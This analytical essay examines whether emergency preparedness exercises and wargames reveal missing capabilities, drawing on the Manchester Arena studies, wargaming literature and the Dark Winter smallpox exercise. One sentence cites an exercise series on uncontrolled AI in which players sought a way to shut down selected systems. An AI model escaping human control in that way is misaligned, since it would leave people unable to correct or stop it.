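The most familiar kind is a shortfall in a capability that is already defined, such as the county's 1,800 missing shelter places. Similarly, Central Texas wants to be ready to accept credentials from 45 partner organisations within 15 minutes of an event but needs six hours. Its badge-making machine recently broke and is too old to repair. The region knows its target and how far it falls short, and can repeat the measurement once it has bought a new machine and agreed on how to vet people.

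In other cases people can name a capability that none of them has. A doctor at the chlorine town's seminar might say that the hospital needs an antidote. Chlorine has no antidote, so doctors give oxygen and support the patient's breathing while the lungs recover. The town could set a target for the antidote, such as treating 200 people within two hours, but it would record a shortfall of 100% that no local department could close with money or training. The most the town could do is pass the request to a national health agency and work harder to keep people out of the gas.

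How serious such a gap is depends on whether the capability is missing only locally or everywhere. Central Texas has no cyber incident plans, but it can borrow from places that do. No antidote for chlorine exists, so one would have to come from new research. On an assessment form, both would appear as something the community cannot do at all.

The hardest gap to record is a capability that nobody has thought of. The chlorine town had a mild version of this problem before its tabletop, because nobody had been assigned to watch the wind. No target mentioned the job and no evaluator was checking for it, so the dispatchers could have drilled the alert every week without noticing the gap. The town could also have learned of the job from another department's plan, since fire services elsewhere had been watching the wind for decades. Reading other plans would not reveal a capability that nobody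 anywhere has imagined.

Evaluation guides offer limited help here. FEMA describes critical tasks as activities that emergency managers "routinely plan for", and planners may take them from existing plans, procedures and professional standards. An evaluator who only fills in the guide will record how well people did the expected tasks. FEMA also provides more open methods, including interviews, feedback forms and a group discussion straight after play. Evaluators can also reconstruct the sequence of decisions without referring to a plan, as Holdeman described at TOPOFF 2. An unexpected need can enter the after-action report through any of these methods if somebody notices it.

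If nobody noticed that a capability was missing, the annual assessment would not reveal the gap, because a capability that has not been named has no target and its absence does not lower any score. A community could meet all 39 of FEMA's standard targets and still lack that capability.

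## Does moving up the sequence improve performance?

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether moving up the sequence improves performance. Researchers have found that exercises teach people their roles and expose faults in plans, and one study suggests that recent practice helped hospitals respond to a terrorist attack. But none of the main reviews since 2016 appears to include a comparison between organisations that followed the sequence and those that did not.

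The broadest review, *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017), covers 86 studies, about three-quarters of them American. Participants commonly felt better prepared afterwards and understood their own and their partners' roles better, and organisations found gaps in their plans and procedures. Only a few studies followed participants into their later work or a real emergency, so it is unclear whether these benefits last.

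Part of the difficulty is how organisations evaluate exercises. *Scoping the field of disaster exercise evaluation* (Beerens and Tehler, 2016) reviews this subject. NIPV's *Evalueren van crisisoefeningen*, a Dutch factsheet based on their work, reports that evaluators treat each exercise as a separate case and could learn more by pooling their data. Beerens's later thesis, *Improving disaster response evaluations*, concludes that it is unclear whether current evaluations achieve their purpose. A country could therefore have many after-action reports without knowing whether its responders are improving.

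More recent reviewers have similar complaints. Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, reviewed 29 studies to learn which exercises are effective. They concluded that each type has benefits and limitations, and called for more rigorous evaluation. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found 15 relevant studies, ten of which described a single exercise. Only six of the 15 gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria.

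### Confidence, knowledge and performance

These studies measure different things. For example, a survey after the chlorine town's tabletop would have recorded the dispatcher's confidence but not the slow alert that the drill later revealed.

*Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) groups the results of 13 studies by what the researchers measured. Five studies measured self-reported confidence, eight tested knowledge, and eight scored performance during the exercise. Only two examined what participants did afterwards in their real work.

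Participants' ratings are usually favourable. After a pandemic tabletop described in *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed they were better prepared for a future emergency. Ratings are more moderate in *Collaboration Exercises in Emergency Work*, which pooled seven surveys of 477 people who had practised working with other emergency services. They rated their learning 3.54 out of 5 on average.

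Knowledge tests are more objective but cover a narrow part of a response. The only randomised trial that Prashanth and colleagues found involved 83 paramedic students in Thailand, who spent 40 minutes sorting ten simulated victims by urgency under three protocols. The researchers tested them again a week later. A trial like this can show whether students remember the rules for sorting patients, but not whether several agencies can work together, which the later HSEEP exercises are mainly meant to test.

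The cleanest way to compare performance between exercises is to repeat the same scenario. In a pilot study, *Combining performance and outcome indicators can be used in a standardized way*, trained evaluators scored two full-scale aircraft exercises with the same set-up, one in 2008 and one in 2010. Command at the scene scored 3 points in 2008 and 15 in 2010. With only two exercises and no comparison group, the improvement could have come from practice, different staff or something else that changed in those two years.

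A larger Dutch study found no clear improvement. Verheul, Dückers and colleagues (2018), in *Disaster exercises to prepare hospitals for Mass Casualty Incidents*, examined whether hospitals' strategic crisis teams learned from taking part in exercises. They counted the items for improvement in each hospital's first and last evaluation reports, across 14 categories. The number rose in six categories, fell in six and stayed the same in two, so the researchers could not establish that the teams had learned anything.

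That result may understate progress, because a harder scenario or a more demanding evaluator could also produce more items for improvement. The same problem affects any series that follows FEMA's advice to make exercises steadily more complex. A team that makes ten mistakes in a simple exercise and ten in a difficult one has probably improved, even though the count is the same. To measure progress, planners would need to repeat at least one task under the same conditions, as the town in the chlorine example did when it drilled its alert twice.

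### Two exercises before the Manchester Arena bombing

Real emergencies would provide a better test, but large ones are rare. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (Savoia et al., 2014) points out that this leaves too few events for many statistical methods. By 2014, the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, but there was little systematic data for comparing one programme with another.

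The strongest evidence from a real event comes from Manchester, England, where health services held two exercises shortly before an attack. Exercise Elsa, on 22 March 2017, was a one-day tabletop for 108 people, mostly commanders. Exercise Socrates, a week later, was an operations-based exercise in which staff treated and distributed 187 simulated casualties in real time. Both used a new plan for sending casualties to different hospitals. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment. Health services used the new plan that night, although it was still unfinished.

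Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to attacks in Britain, 79 of them in Manchester. They compared 36 people who had taken part in a recent exercise with 50 who had not. The groups differed significantly on only one of 18 measures, the rating of their own training, which averaged 3.61 in the exercise group and 3.06 in the other. They rated their own performance in the response similarly (4.06 and 3.94), and about nine in ten people in each group said their role had been clear.

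One explanation is that the exercises raised confidence without improving performance. Another is that staff who had practised also helped those who had not, which would make the groups look alike. The researchers' interviews with 21 responders partly support this, since participants described colleagues who were glad to have someone there who knew what to do. Skryabina and colleagues also suspect their rating scale was too coarse to pick up differences between experienced staff.

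The interviews contain more specific evidence of a benefit. One responder said health services would not have used the new casualty plan without the confidence they had gained from Socrates. Another kept operating theatre space free for head injuries, as they had learned to do in the exercise, and believed this saved lives. Staff had also fixed problems with blood supplies between the exercise and the attack.

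Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. This seems too strong, because the findings rest on responders' accounts of themselves, and people who valued the exercises may have been more willing to answer. Three of the researchers worked for the department that delivered the exercises, although not on the delivery teams. Still, the decision to use the new plan is a concrete change that seems unlikely to have come from general confidence alone.

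The benefit may also fade. The bombing came only two months after the exercises, and several responders said the procedures were still fresh in their minds. One panicked for a couple of minutes, then found a card listing the required actions and worked through them as in training. That responder did not know whether the same would have happened six months after the exercise.

### Discussion-based and operations-based exercises compared

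Of the 28 Manchester respondents who had taken part in Socrates, the operations-based exercise, 24 (86%) said it had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who had taken part in Elsa, the tabletop. However, the exercises had different audiences. Socrates let hospital staff practise the kind of work they would do on the night of the attack, while Elsa was mainly for commanders. Skryabina and colleagues considered the groups too small to analyse the effect of each exercise in detail.

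A larger comparison had a similar result. *Outcome of collaborative emergency exercises* (Roud, Gausdal and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 173 full-time emergency staff in Norway and Canada about tabletop and full-scale exercises. Respondents rated both highly, but thought they learned more from full-scale exercises and found them more useful. These are again opinions, and respondents may have preferred full-scale exercises simply because they are more memorable. The survey also did not account for the higher cost of full-scale exercises.

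These opinions are hard to replace with measurements. According to DomPrep, a trade publication for emergency managers, evaluators can time how long participants take to set up a command post, but tabletops have no comparable measure and no industry standard for effectiveness.

The problems that each kind of exercise exposes are easier to compare. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) draws lessons from 31 tabletops with American health departments. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2024) reviews 36 studies of operations-based exercises. Six of these studies covered Emergo-type exercises, the format used in Socrates. In this format, staff usually move paper casualties and magnetic symbols around whiteboards.

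| Exercise | Examples of problems found |
|---|---|
| Tabletop | Weaknesses in disease surveillance, communications, command and plans for a surge of patients |
| Emergo-type exercise | Inefficient use of medical resources; gaps in plans; poor communication between agencies |
| Drill | Unsuitable or inefficient equipment; errors in treatment and decontamination |
| Functional exercise | Late delivery of supplies; trouble controlling crowds; no legal cover for outside staff |
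| Full-scale exercise | Lost track of patients; too little hospital security; language barriers with casualties |

Tabletops mostly found problems with who makes decisions, who informs whom and whether plans allow for enough patients. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (Biddinger, Savoia and colleagues, 2010) reports similar problems, including unclear leadership, weak communication with the public and limited laboratory capacity. Its findings describe which problems came up, so they do not show which type of exercise is better at finding them.

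Operations-based exercises also revealed practical problems that participants are unlikely to notice in conversation. For example, contaminated casualties in some exercises could have walked into clean parts of the hospital. Skryabina and colleagues cite earlier work in which practice under pressure revealed errors that discussions had missed. Participants may also recognise this limit of discussions. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* (Dausey and Moore, 2014) found that participants in exercises across Asia, the Middle East and Africa gave their lowest ratings to how well the exercises identified key gaps.

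Discussion-based and operations-based exercises can still find some of the same problems. The functional exercise in the table exposed missing legal cover, which a lawyer at a tabletop might have spotted for much less money. Ratwatte and colleagues also did not assess the quality of the studies they reviewed, and five of the 36 studies did not explain how the exercise was evaluated. The table therefore shows what each type of exercise can find, but is little help in judging how often it does so.

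Experience with Emergo suggests that an operations-based exercise may not need to move real people and equipment to be valuable. Ratwatte and colleagues found that Emergo exposed many of the same problems as live exercises, although none of the Emergo studies reported results on teamwork or command. British hospitals have not been able to count Emergo as a live exercise since 2016, yet in Manchester, the exercise that most responders credited was an Emergo one. Having to make decisions in real time, with limited beds and staff, may have mattered more than realistic surroundings.

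### Has anyone tested the order?

A direct test would compare a group that began with discussion-based exercises with one that went straight to operations-based ones. The reviews include no such study. The closest evidence is in the Manchester figures, where eight respondents had attended the tabletop and then the operations-based exercise a week later. Five of those eight said Socrates had helped them, compared with 19 of the 20 who had attended only Socrates.

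This is weak evidence against the sequence, because the numbers are tiny and the people who attended both exercises may have had different jobs from those who attended one. The order may also have helped the organisation more than the individuals. Commanders discussed the casualty plan at Elsa, hospitals tried it at Socrates, and the region then relied on it in an emergency, which is how a building-block series should work. But without a similar city that skipped the tabletop to compare with, nobody can tell how much Elsa contributed.

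Preparation before a tabletop has slightly more support. Four of the studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed combined training with a tabletop, and several recommended teaching participants about the hazard or their roles beforehand. These recommendations were based largely on participants' feedback and organisers' reflections.

Apart from citing cost savings, practitioners argue for the full sequence mostly from experience. In a toolkit from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, states demonstrate their plan for the national medical stockpile in a tabletop, then a functional exercise, then a full-scale one. Skryabina and colleagues mention the common advice to hold tabletops first, citing a World Health Organization manual and two articles, one of which describes lessons from a single regional exercise in 2000.

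*Exercises Gone Wrong*, a set of training slides from Wichita State University, uses failed exercises to argue for following the sequence. It names organisations' lack of readiness as the biggest problem, and the first reason it lists is that they "had not done a table top". That explanation fits some of its examples better than others. A doctor who refused to allow an exercise in the emergency department might have agreed after an earlier discussion. But a tabletop would probably not have revealed that an ambulance wouldn't start or that a decontamination tent lacked the parts to run water, because nobody uses the equipment in a tabletop.

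A fair trial would be simple to design. Researchers could recruit hospitals with similar experience and randomly assign half to a tabletop, while staff at the others spent the same number of hours reading the plan. Every hospital would then go through the same functional exercise, and evaluators would score it without knowing how the staff had prepared. By the usual rule of thumb, the trial would need about 64 hospitals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a moderate difference (half a standard deviation).

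At the prices in Santa Ana's files, a trial with 128 functional exercises and 64 tabletops would cost roughly $9 million to $16 million. That is no more than the estimate for TOPOFF 2, so a national programme could afford it. The trial would show whether discussion helps hospitals carry out a plan they already have, but a different test would be needed to show whether discussion can reveal something the plan leaves out.

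## How can a discussion reveal a missing capability, and how can it mislead?

A discussion can reveal a missing capability when players make a decision and then find that nobody can carry it out. Suppose the chlorine town holds another tabletop, and this time the facilitator continues the scenario after the leak stops.

It is 6 p.m. in the scenario. The railway's contractor has closed the valve and the cloud has thinned. The facilitator reads out a message that 900 households want to go home, the shelters are full, and the temperature will fall below freezing tonight. "They can go back once somebody's tested the houses," the mayor says. The school superintendent asks who does that. The fire chief has two handheld detectors, and both are at the tank. The railway's officer tests the air beside the track but not inside houses. The hospital has no detectors, and the county health officer had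 assumed that the fire department would do the testing. Nobody at the table can declare a house safe, and the evaluator writes that down.

The scenario gave the mayor a decision that couldn't wait. To carry it out, the mayor relied on a capability without checking that it existed. The superintendent asked who had it, and every organisation that might have had it said no. If any one of these steps had been missing, the group would probably have missed the gap. If the evening had been mild and the shelters had had room, for example, the players might have agreed to look into it the next day. The superintendent's question is the easiest step to skip because officials are often too polite to ask it, so a good facilitator will ask it routinely. A drill would not have helped, because the town has no procedure for clearing houses.

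Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, describes two similar moments in real games from his time at the US Naval War College, where he chaired the wargaming department. Players in one game learned that none of the military services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. In another, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally and couldn't expect it to arrive automatically. Both findings were useful, but the first was a shortfall in a familiar capability and the second was a rule that federal officials already knew. Neither shows that players can discover a means of response that nobody has thought of.

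### Why a group may notice what an analyst misses

The best-known argument that discussions can reveal a missing capability comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist and strategist who won a Nobel prize in 2005. The blog Conversable Economist (2020) reprints long extracts from his 1987 chapter "The Role of War Games and Exercises", including what he called an impossibility theorem. However rigorous or imaginative people are, they cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to" them, because anyone who could write down an item would already have thought of it.

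Other people can supply the item because different things occur to them. In a game they also act on their ideas, which can create a situation that nobody planned. The mayor's offhand condition about testing houses created such a situation for everyone else at the table.

The theorem gives only limited support for discussions. A group has its own list of things that would never occur to any of its members, and inviting more people can shorten that list but not empty it. Schelling was also defending games in particular, as a source of insights that people could not get through "analysis, reflection, and discussion". Rubel similarly thinks the results of a real game deserve more trust than those of an event where participants only talk, which wargamers call a BOGSAT ("bunch of guys sitting around a table").

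On this view, a seminar would be a poor way to look for missing capabilities. A tabletop could work well or poorly, depending on the facilitator. The town's players had no opponent, but the mayor had to commit to a decision, which led to the next problem. A facilitator who holds players to their decisions probably keeps much of the advantage Schelling had in mind, while one who only collects opinions about a scenario loses most of it.

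Edward Parson, who works mainly on environmental policy and negotiation, took a broader view in the 1996 chapter "What Can You Learn from a Game?". According to A Horse of Peas' *Parson* (2007), a gaming blog post, the chapter considers four uses of games: running experiments, teaching decision-makers, prompting creativity and insight, and combining knowledge from different fields. Parson thought most of the value so far had come from creativity and insight. Complex games make poor experiments because nobody can control all the conditions or repeat the games often enough. Combining knowledge looked promising, but few people had tried it.

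Parson considered a "sober, critical" debriefing essential. Participants use it to compare the game's insights with their own experience, and they can tell the designers if the problem was unrealistic. When a game suggests that a capability is missing, the debriefing is the first chance for someone to object that the need came from a quirk of the scenario.

In the "Day After" format, which RAND researchers developed, players also return to the time before the crisis and consider what could have made a better response possible. A Horse of Peas compares this to a pre-mortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and look for the reasons. The town's players could use this step to turn the mayor's request into a proposal, such as buying detectors or hiring a contractor.

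### Exploring a problem and evaluating a solution

Perla and Branting (1986), in *Wargames, Exercises, and Analysis*, distinguish wargames from exercises mainly by whether real forces move. Players in a wargame make decisions that change what happens next, and analysts study why they made them. In an exercise, crews operate real ships and aircraft, and analysts measure how well they perform. HSEEP would call this kind of exercise operations-based, and a wargame is closest to what HSEEP calls a game.

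Perla and Branting's example is whether aircraft carriers could operate in waters with hostile Soviet submarines. Analysts can calculate the chance of destroying a submarine before it fires. In a wargame, civilian officials might impose rules of engagement that the analysts hadn't considered. Finally, crews can practise the operation at sea and replace some assumed figures with measurements. Perla and Branting believe wargames can help participants discover "what they don't know they don't know", but they leave measurement to exercises.

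Rubel, drawing on work by John Hanley, says that planners can calculate an answer if they know the odds, as they might for a submarine's position. But if they understand too little about a problem to define its main elements, a game may be the only way to examine it. The game's results are then "indicative", meaning they suggest possibilities and likely causes and effects but don't prove anything.

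Elizabeth Bartels, who designs national security games, makes a related distinction between broad and focused questions in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*. A game about a broad question, such as how agencies could handle a problem better, tends to produce areas for further study. A game about a more focused question, such as how an adversary will react to a new technology, often produces a specific hypothesis.

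Exploring a problem therefore calls for a different design from evaluating a solution. To explore the problem, the town's organisers would leave the mayor's options open and record what players tried to use. If they wanted to evaluate a solution, they would give players a draft plan for testing houses and ask them to find its faults. An organiser looking for missing capabilities should start with exploration and expect it to produce questions rather than a list of capabilities to acquire.

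### When players assume the capability exists

If the superintendent had kept quiet, the mayor's plan to test the houses would have gone into the notes as a sensible decision. Players can easily miss a gap this way.

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a guide to how military games fail, describes a version of this called the "hand wave", in which umpires allow something without checking that it is possible. In an essay printed with the guide, Rubel gives the example of letting a Marine brigade meet its stored equipment at sea, although nobody had shown that it could. Umpires also skip ahead to fit a game into a few days, and assume that players made certain decisions in the meantime. If the facilitator had ended the town's tabletop when the valve closed, the discussion would never have reached the question of the empty houses.

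Rubel proposes that umpires log each major assumption so that analysts can see which results depend on it. Hand waves can be justified in a game about future capabilities, as long as someone keeps this log. At a tabletop, the facilitator could ask who would do each task, with what equipment and how soon, and an evaluator could list the answers to be checked afterwards.

If someone checks the log's entries, this should catch many of the assumptions people say aloud, such as the dispatcher's ten-minute estimate in the town's earlier tabletop. The log is much less useful for an assumption everyone shares, because nobody will think to write it down.

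### When players ask for something that could never work

Players under pressure may also wish for the impossible. The doctor who wanted an antidote to chlorine identified a real medical need, but evaluators would be wrong to list the antidote as a capability the town should acquire.

One remedy is to restate the request as a function. The doctor needs patients to survive until their lungs recover, and extra breathing equipment might help the hospital keep more of them alive that long. Another is to check feasibility after the game. In a later article for War on the Rocks, Bartels suggests that an office looking for new technology could use a game to identify candidates and then model the most promising ones. Bartels also warns that a game cannot credibly predict how a new weapon will perform.

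These checks work well for chlorine, because doctors understand what it does to the body. With an unfamiliar hazard, specialists may disagree about what is possible, and an error in a model may rule out something that could happen. Rubel recalls a student wargame in which players kept complaining about a computer simulation's results for their aircraft. The staff found that the simulation rated tactical aircraft only 25% effective at night, apparently because a programmer had written that part before modern night-vision equipment arrived. A player who had proposed a night operation would have seen a workable idea fail. Reviewers who reject a request should therefore record why, so that others can reconsider it when the facts change.

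### When the scenario supplies the answer

Designers can build a finding into a scenario without meaning to. The cold night and full shelters pushed the town's mayor towards sending people home. If the facilitator had added that no air-testing teams were available, players who reported that gap would only have been repeating what they had been told. A real exercise series on uncontrolled AI raises the same concern. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players wanted a way to shut down selected systems, in a scenario where the government was already considering a shutdown.

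Sometimes the organisers steer the play as well. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, American commanders on the brink of war had to act fast to avoid catastrophic casualties. A small group played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed it to decide quickly and aggressively. This let the commanders strike first and win a crushing victory. The conclusion afterwards was that fast, networked command was very valuable, but Rubel thinks the unrealistic national leadership made it invalid.

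Analysts can guard against this by writing down what they expect before anyone plays. *Illustrating a Model-Game-Model Paradigm for Using Human Wargames in Analysis* (Davis, 2017) describes a test of this approach on a crisis in Korea. The researchers built a model of the problem, then ran a wargame in Seoul to explore options and uncertainties. The game confirmed much of the model but exposed shortcomings, and the researchers added options and considerations.

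A simpler remedy is for emergency planners to list every capability they expect players to ask for before the exercise, and seal the list until play ends. A request already on the list would at most confirm a need the planners had anticipated. This is probably the most useful of the remedies, because it separates what the players contributed from what the planners already knew. But lazy planners could write a short list, which would make the players' requests look more original than they were. The choice of crisis also limits the results. A chlorine scenario mostly reveals needs that chlorine creates, so planners would have to run other scenarios to find the rest.

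### When nobody in the room knows enough

Players without the right expertise can overlook a gap, or report one that specialists closed years ago. They may also not realize how little they know. *Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (Downes-Martin, 2009) cites research by psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning in which people in the lowest quarter for competence tended to place themselves in the second-highest quarter. The games Downes-Martin worked on had the same problem. In one, Unified Course 04, several players claimed world-class expertise in 20 or more novel concepts.

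Downes-Martin recommends surveying players beforehand and perhaps testing them, spreading the real experts across the teams, and qualifying each finding by how much the group knew. He also suggests playing repeatedly with the same core group. The organisers of a chlorine scenario could invite a toxicologist, but Downes-Martin acknowledges that there are few experts to invite when the problem is new. Repeated play will make people better at the game but may not make them better at handling the real problem.

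A finding that recurs across exercises is also less convincing when the same people took part in them. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave more weight to a finding the more games it came up in. But the same senior people tended to attend game after game and make similar comments each time, so some findings looked stronger than they were.

Separate groups would provide better evidence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each group has a 20% chance of noticing a particular gap. With five independent groups, the chance that at least one notices it is:

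1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The calculation holds only if the groups are independent. Five groups of emergency managers with the same training may share a blind spot, and then the fifth adds almost nothing. Organisers could keep a core group that builds up expertise and bring in outsiders with different backgrounds to check its findings.

### Showing that a capability is absent or that it works

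The fire chief is a good source on how many detectors the department owns. The chief might exaggerate a shortage to get more money, but anyone can check the inventory. If the chief said that a new team could test 900 homes in two days, that would be a prediction. Its accuracy would depend on training, equipment and how many front doors are locked, and the people at the table can't test any of these.

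A plan needs every link to hold, so finding one missing link is also enough to show that it will fail. Downes-Martin similarly argues that a game can provide evidence against a proposal but never for it, because each game follows a single path through an enormous number of possible decisions. "Never" seems too strong, because a plan that survives determined attempts to break it deserves a little more confidence than one that nobody has challenged, though such a plan is still far from a working capability.

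A discussion is also better evidence that the participants' organisations lack a capability than that no one has it. The town's players could establish that none of their own organisations tests houses, but they could not speak for the state environmental agency, which had sent nobody, and still less for the rest of the country.

Capabilities that consist of deciding and communicating are a partial exception. Rubel points out that when players sit in separate command posts with real communications equipment, they really are commanding and coordinating, even though the war is simulated. Observers can treat what they see much like experimental data, though a single game provides little of it. Similarly, officials who agree on an evacuation order within ten minutes at a tabletop give some evidence that they could do so in an emergency.

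Planners need an operations-based exercise for anything physical, and even that has limits. Thompson (1982) warns in *Did We Learn Anything From That Exercise?* that naval exercises distort battle in ways that prevent commanders from applying the results directly to real situations.

### Criteria for accepting a discovery

A vivid game can influence policy whether or not its findings are right. Perla and McGrady argue in *Why Wargaming Works* (2011) that players absorb a game much as they would a real experience, "for good or ill". They give the example of President Bill Clinton, who was alarmed by a novel about bioterrorism at about the time of a White House wargame on the same subject in March 1998. He called a special cabinet meeting and then asked Congress to add $294 million to the counterterrorism budget. He also asked intelligence experts whether the novel was credible, which other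 officials may not do.

In 2006 Rubel complained that wargamers had no accepted criteria for telling sound games from flawed ones. For the narrower claim that an exercise discovered a missing capability, the remedies for the four failures suggest these conditions:

1. The record shows which decision the players could not carry out, and the players themselves raised the need during play or the debriefing.
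2. Someone can describe what the capability must do, for whom and roughly how fast, without naming a product.
3. The capability did not appear in the scenario, the briefing, the options given to players or the organisers' sealed list.
4. Every organisation that might plausibly have the capability, including those that did not attend, has confirmed that it does not.
5. Specialists in the subject know of no physical or legal reason why it could not work.
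6. A different group, playing a different version of the scenario, runs into the same need.

The first condition excludes needs that analysts infer from their notes, which Smith and colleagues also collected. Such needs may be real, but the analysts discovered them, perhaps with help from the players. Similarly, a capability on the organisers' sealed list may be urgently needed, but it doesn't count as a discovery of the exercise. A new finding cannot yet meet the last condition, so officials should treat it as provisional and fund another exercise before buying equipment.

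The town's finding fails the fourth condition. The next morning, the county health officer calls the state environmental agency and learns that it has a contractor who can test 30 homes a day. At that rate, the last of the 900 households would wait a month to go home. The town still has a serious shortfall, and it should invite the state agency to its next discussion.

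## Have earlier exercises found capabilities that did not exist?

Earlier exercises have found serious gaps, but three well-documented American ones turned up very little that specialists didn't already know. Dark Winter (2001) dealt with smallpox, Hurricane Pam (2004) with the flooding of New Orleans, and Crimson Contagion (2019) with pandemic influenza. A related emergency followed each within 14 months, but that timing doesn't show that the exercises discovered anything new. Players can be surprised by a need that experts have known about for years, and officials can hear about a need and still do nothing.

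### Dark Winter: smallpox and the vaccine supply

Dark Winter took place at Andrews Air Force Base on 22–23 June 2001. Twelve current and former senior officials played members of the US National Security Council. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. *Dark Winter*, the organisers' account from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, calls the event both a tabletop exercise and a war game. In HSEEP terms it falls between an advanced tabletop and a game, because the players' decisions changed what happened later in the scenario.

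The players held three meetings that covered 13 simulated days in December 2002. In the scenario, terrorists had released smallpox virus in shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Philadelphia and Atlanta, infecting 3,000 people. Smallpox kills about 30% of the people it infects, and doctors had no treatment for it. The United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972, so the designers assumed only about 20% of the population still had some immunity.

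The vaccine supply largely determined what the players could do. According to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), they began with 12 million doses, enough for about 4% of Americans. They chose to vaccinate patients' contacts, an approach called ring vaccination, along with health and safety workers in the affected states, and set some doses aside for the armed forces. Six days later in the scenario, 1.25 million doses remained. By the last meeting, the country had 16,000 cases and no vaccine, and expected no more for at least four weeks. State and federal officials clashed over access to vaccine and measures such as isolation. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) lists the shortage among seven lessons from the exercise.

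However, the players were told about the shortage and did not discover it themselves. The script, Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), includes a slide from the opening briefing that gives the figure of 12 million doses. The same slide includes an existing Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) contract for 40 million more, with first deliveries due in 2004. The players also watched a mock news interview in which an expert complained that there wasn't enough vaccine, as Pitt Med describes. They learned from another slide that the health system had no "surge capacity", meaning no room for a sudden rush of patients. The organisers later listed this lack of capacity as a finding.

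In *Unprepared*, a book about planning for health emergencies, Lakoff explains that the designers wanted to draw attention to problems that biodefence specialists had already identified. These included the limited vaccine supply, poor disease tracking, and the lack of plans for coordinating federal and state officials. The designers openly aimed to make senior security experts aware of these problems and prompt them to act.

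They also chose how fast the disease would spread. After studying 34 European outbreaks, they based their scenario on one in Yugoslavia in 1972. Lakoff reports that they picked its transmission rate because it would produce a cascading crisis, rather than because it was the most likely rate. Each patient infected ten others. Without vaccination or isolation, three further rounds of infection would lead to:

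3,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 3,000,000 new cases

This matches the worst case that health experts described to the players near the end of the exercise. If each patient had infected three people instead of ten, the same three rounds would have led to 81,000 new cases. Lakoff concludes that no decision open to the players could have averted disaster. The exercise therefore gave a vivid picture of running out of vaccine but was a poor guide to how much vaccine the country needed.

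The players did surprise the organisers in one respect. John Hamre, whose think tank had proposed the exercise, expected them to spend their time on the workings of government, but he told Congress that they ended up asking "how do we save democracy in America?" Keating refused to let federal officials turn the states into "leper colonies", and the player acting as attorney general replied that the Civil War had settled the question of federal authority. The designers had planned for a coordination problem and may not have expected such a bitter fight over who was in charge.

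Nunn concluded that "you often don't know what you don't know until you've been tested". That was true of the politicians at the table, and Keating admitted he had known nothing about the threat beforehand, but the people who wrote the briefing slides had known about it for years.

### Who deserves credit for the smallpox stockpile?

The United States did later acquire the vaccine. By March 2002, the manufacturer Acambis was under contract to supply 209 million doses, and officials hoped to stretch the old stock by diluting it. At the time of Atlantic Storm, a later exercise with a similar scenario, the country had enough vaccine for its entire population, according to Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack*.

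The CDC had ordered the first 40 million doses before Dark Winter took place, so the exercise could have influenced at most the other 169 million. Participants testified to a House committee on 23 July 2001, and the organisers also briefed Vice President Dick Cheney and Tom Ridge, the president's homeland security chief. But Ridge took that job only after the attacks of 11 September. In October, the country faced a real bioterrorist attack through letters containing anthrax.

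None of these accounts mentions a larger vaccine order in the 11 weeks between the exercise and 11 September. Most likely, the government paid because of the attacks, and some of the people involved had already learned from Dark Winter what to buy. The exercise may have made the order faster or bigger, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the attacks.

Buying vaccine also proved easier than vaccinating the people who would respond to an attack. After the exercise, Nunn told Congress that emergency workers would need to be vaccinated before an attack, because they couldn't be expected to expose themselves and their families to smallpox. In December 2002, the president announced a programme to do this, and its first stage aimed to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers within 30 days. *How Did the Smallpox Vaccination Program Come About?* (Rose, 2006) reports that roughly 39,000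 people had received the vaccine by the end of 2003, about 8% of the target.

The programme stalled for lack of willing workers, not lack of vaccine. Workers had no reliable compensation if the vaccine injured them, some recipients developed heart problems, and nurses' unions urged their members to refuse. CDC officials argued that enough workers were now immune to mount a credible response, and that numbers alone did not measure preparedness. They may have been right, since ring vaccination needs far fewer vaccinators than there are patients' contacts to vaccinate. Still, in HSEEP terms the vaccine was only part of a capability, and the rest was much harder to get.

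### Hurricane Pam: an exercise that wrote the plan

Officials had known for years before the Hurricane Pam exercise that a strong hurricane could flood New Orleans. The House inquiry's *A Failure of Initiative* gives this threat as the reason FEMA sponsored the exercise. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter in the Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina, traces the project back to 1998, when Hurricane Georges turned away from the city at the last moment. State planners asked FEMA for money in August 2000. They received most of it in 2004 and had to spend it by the end of that September.

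With only six weeks to prepare, the Louisiana planners designed an exercise to create the plan, instead of writing the plan first as usual.

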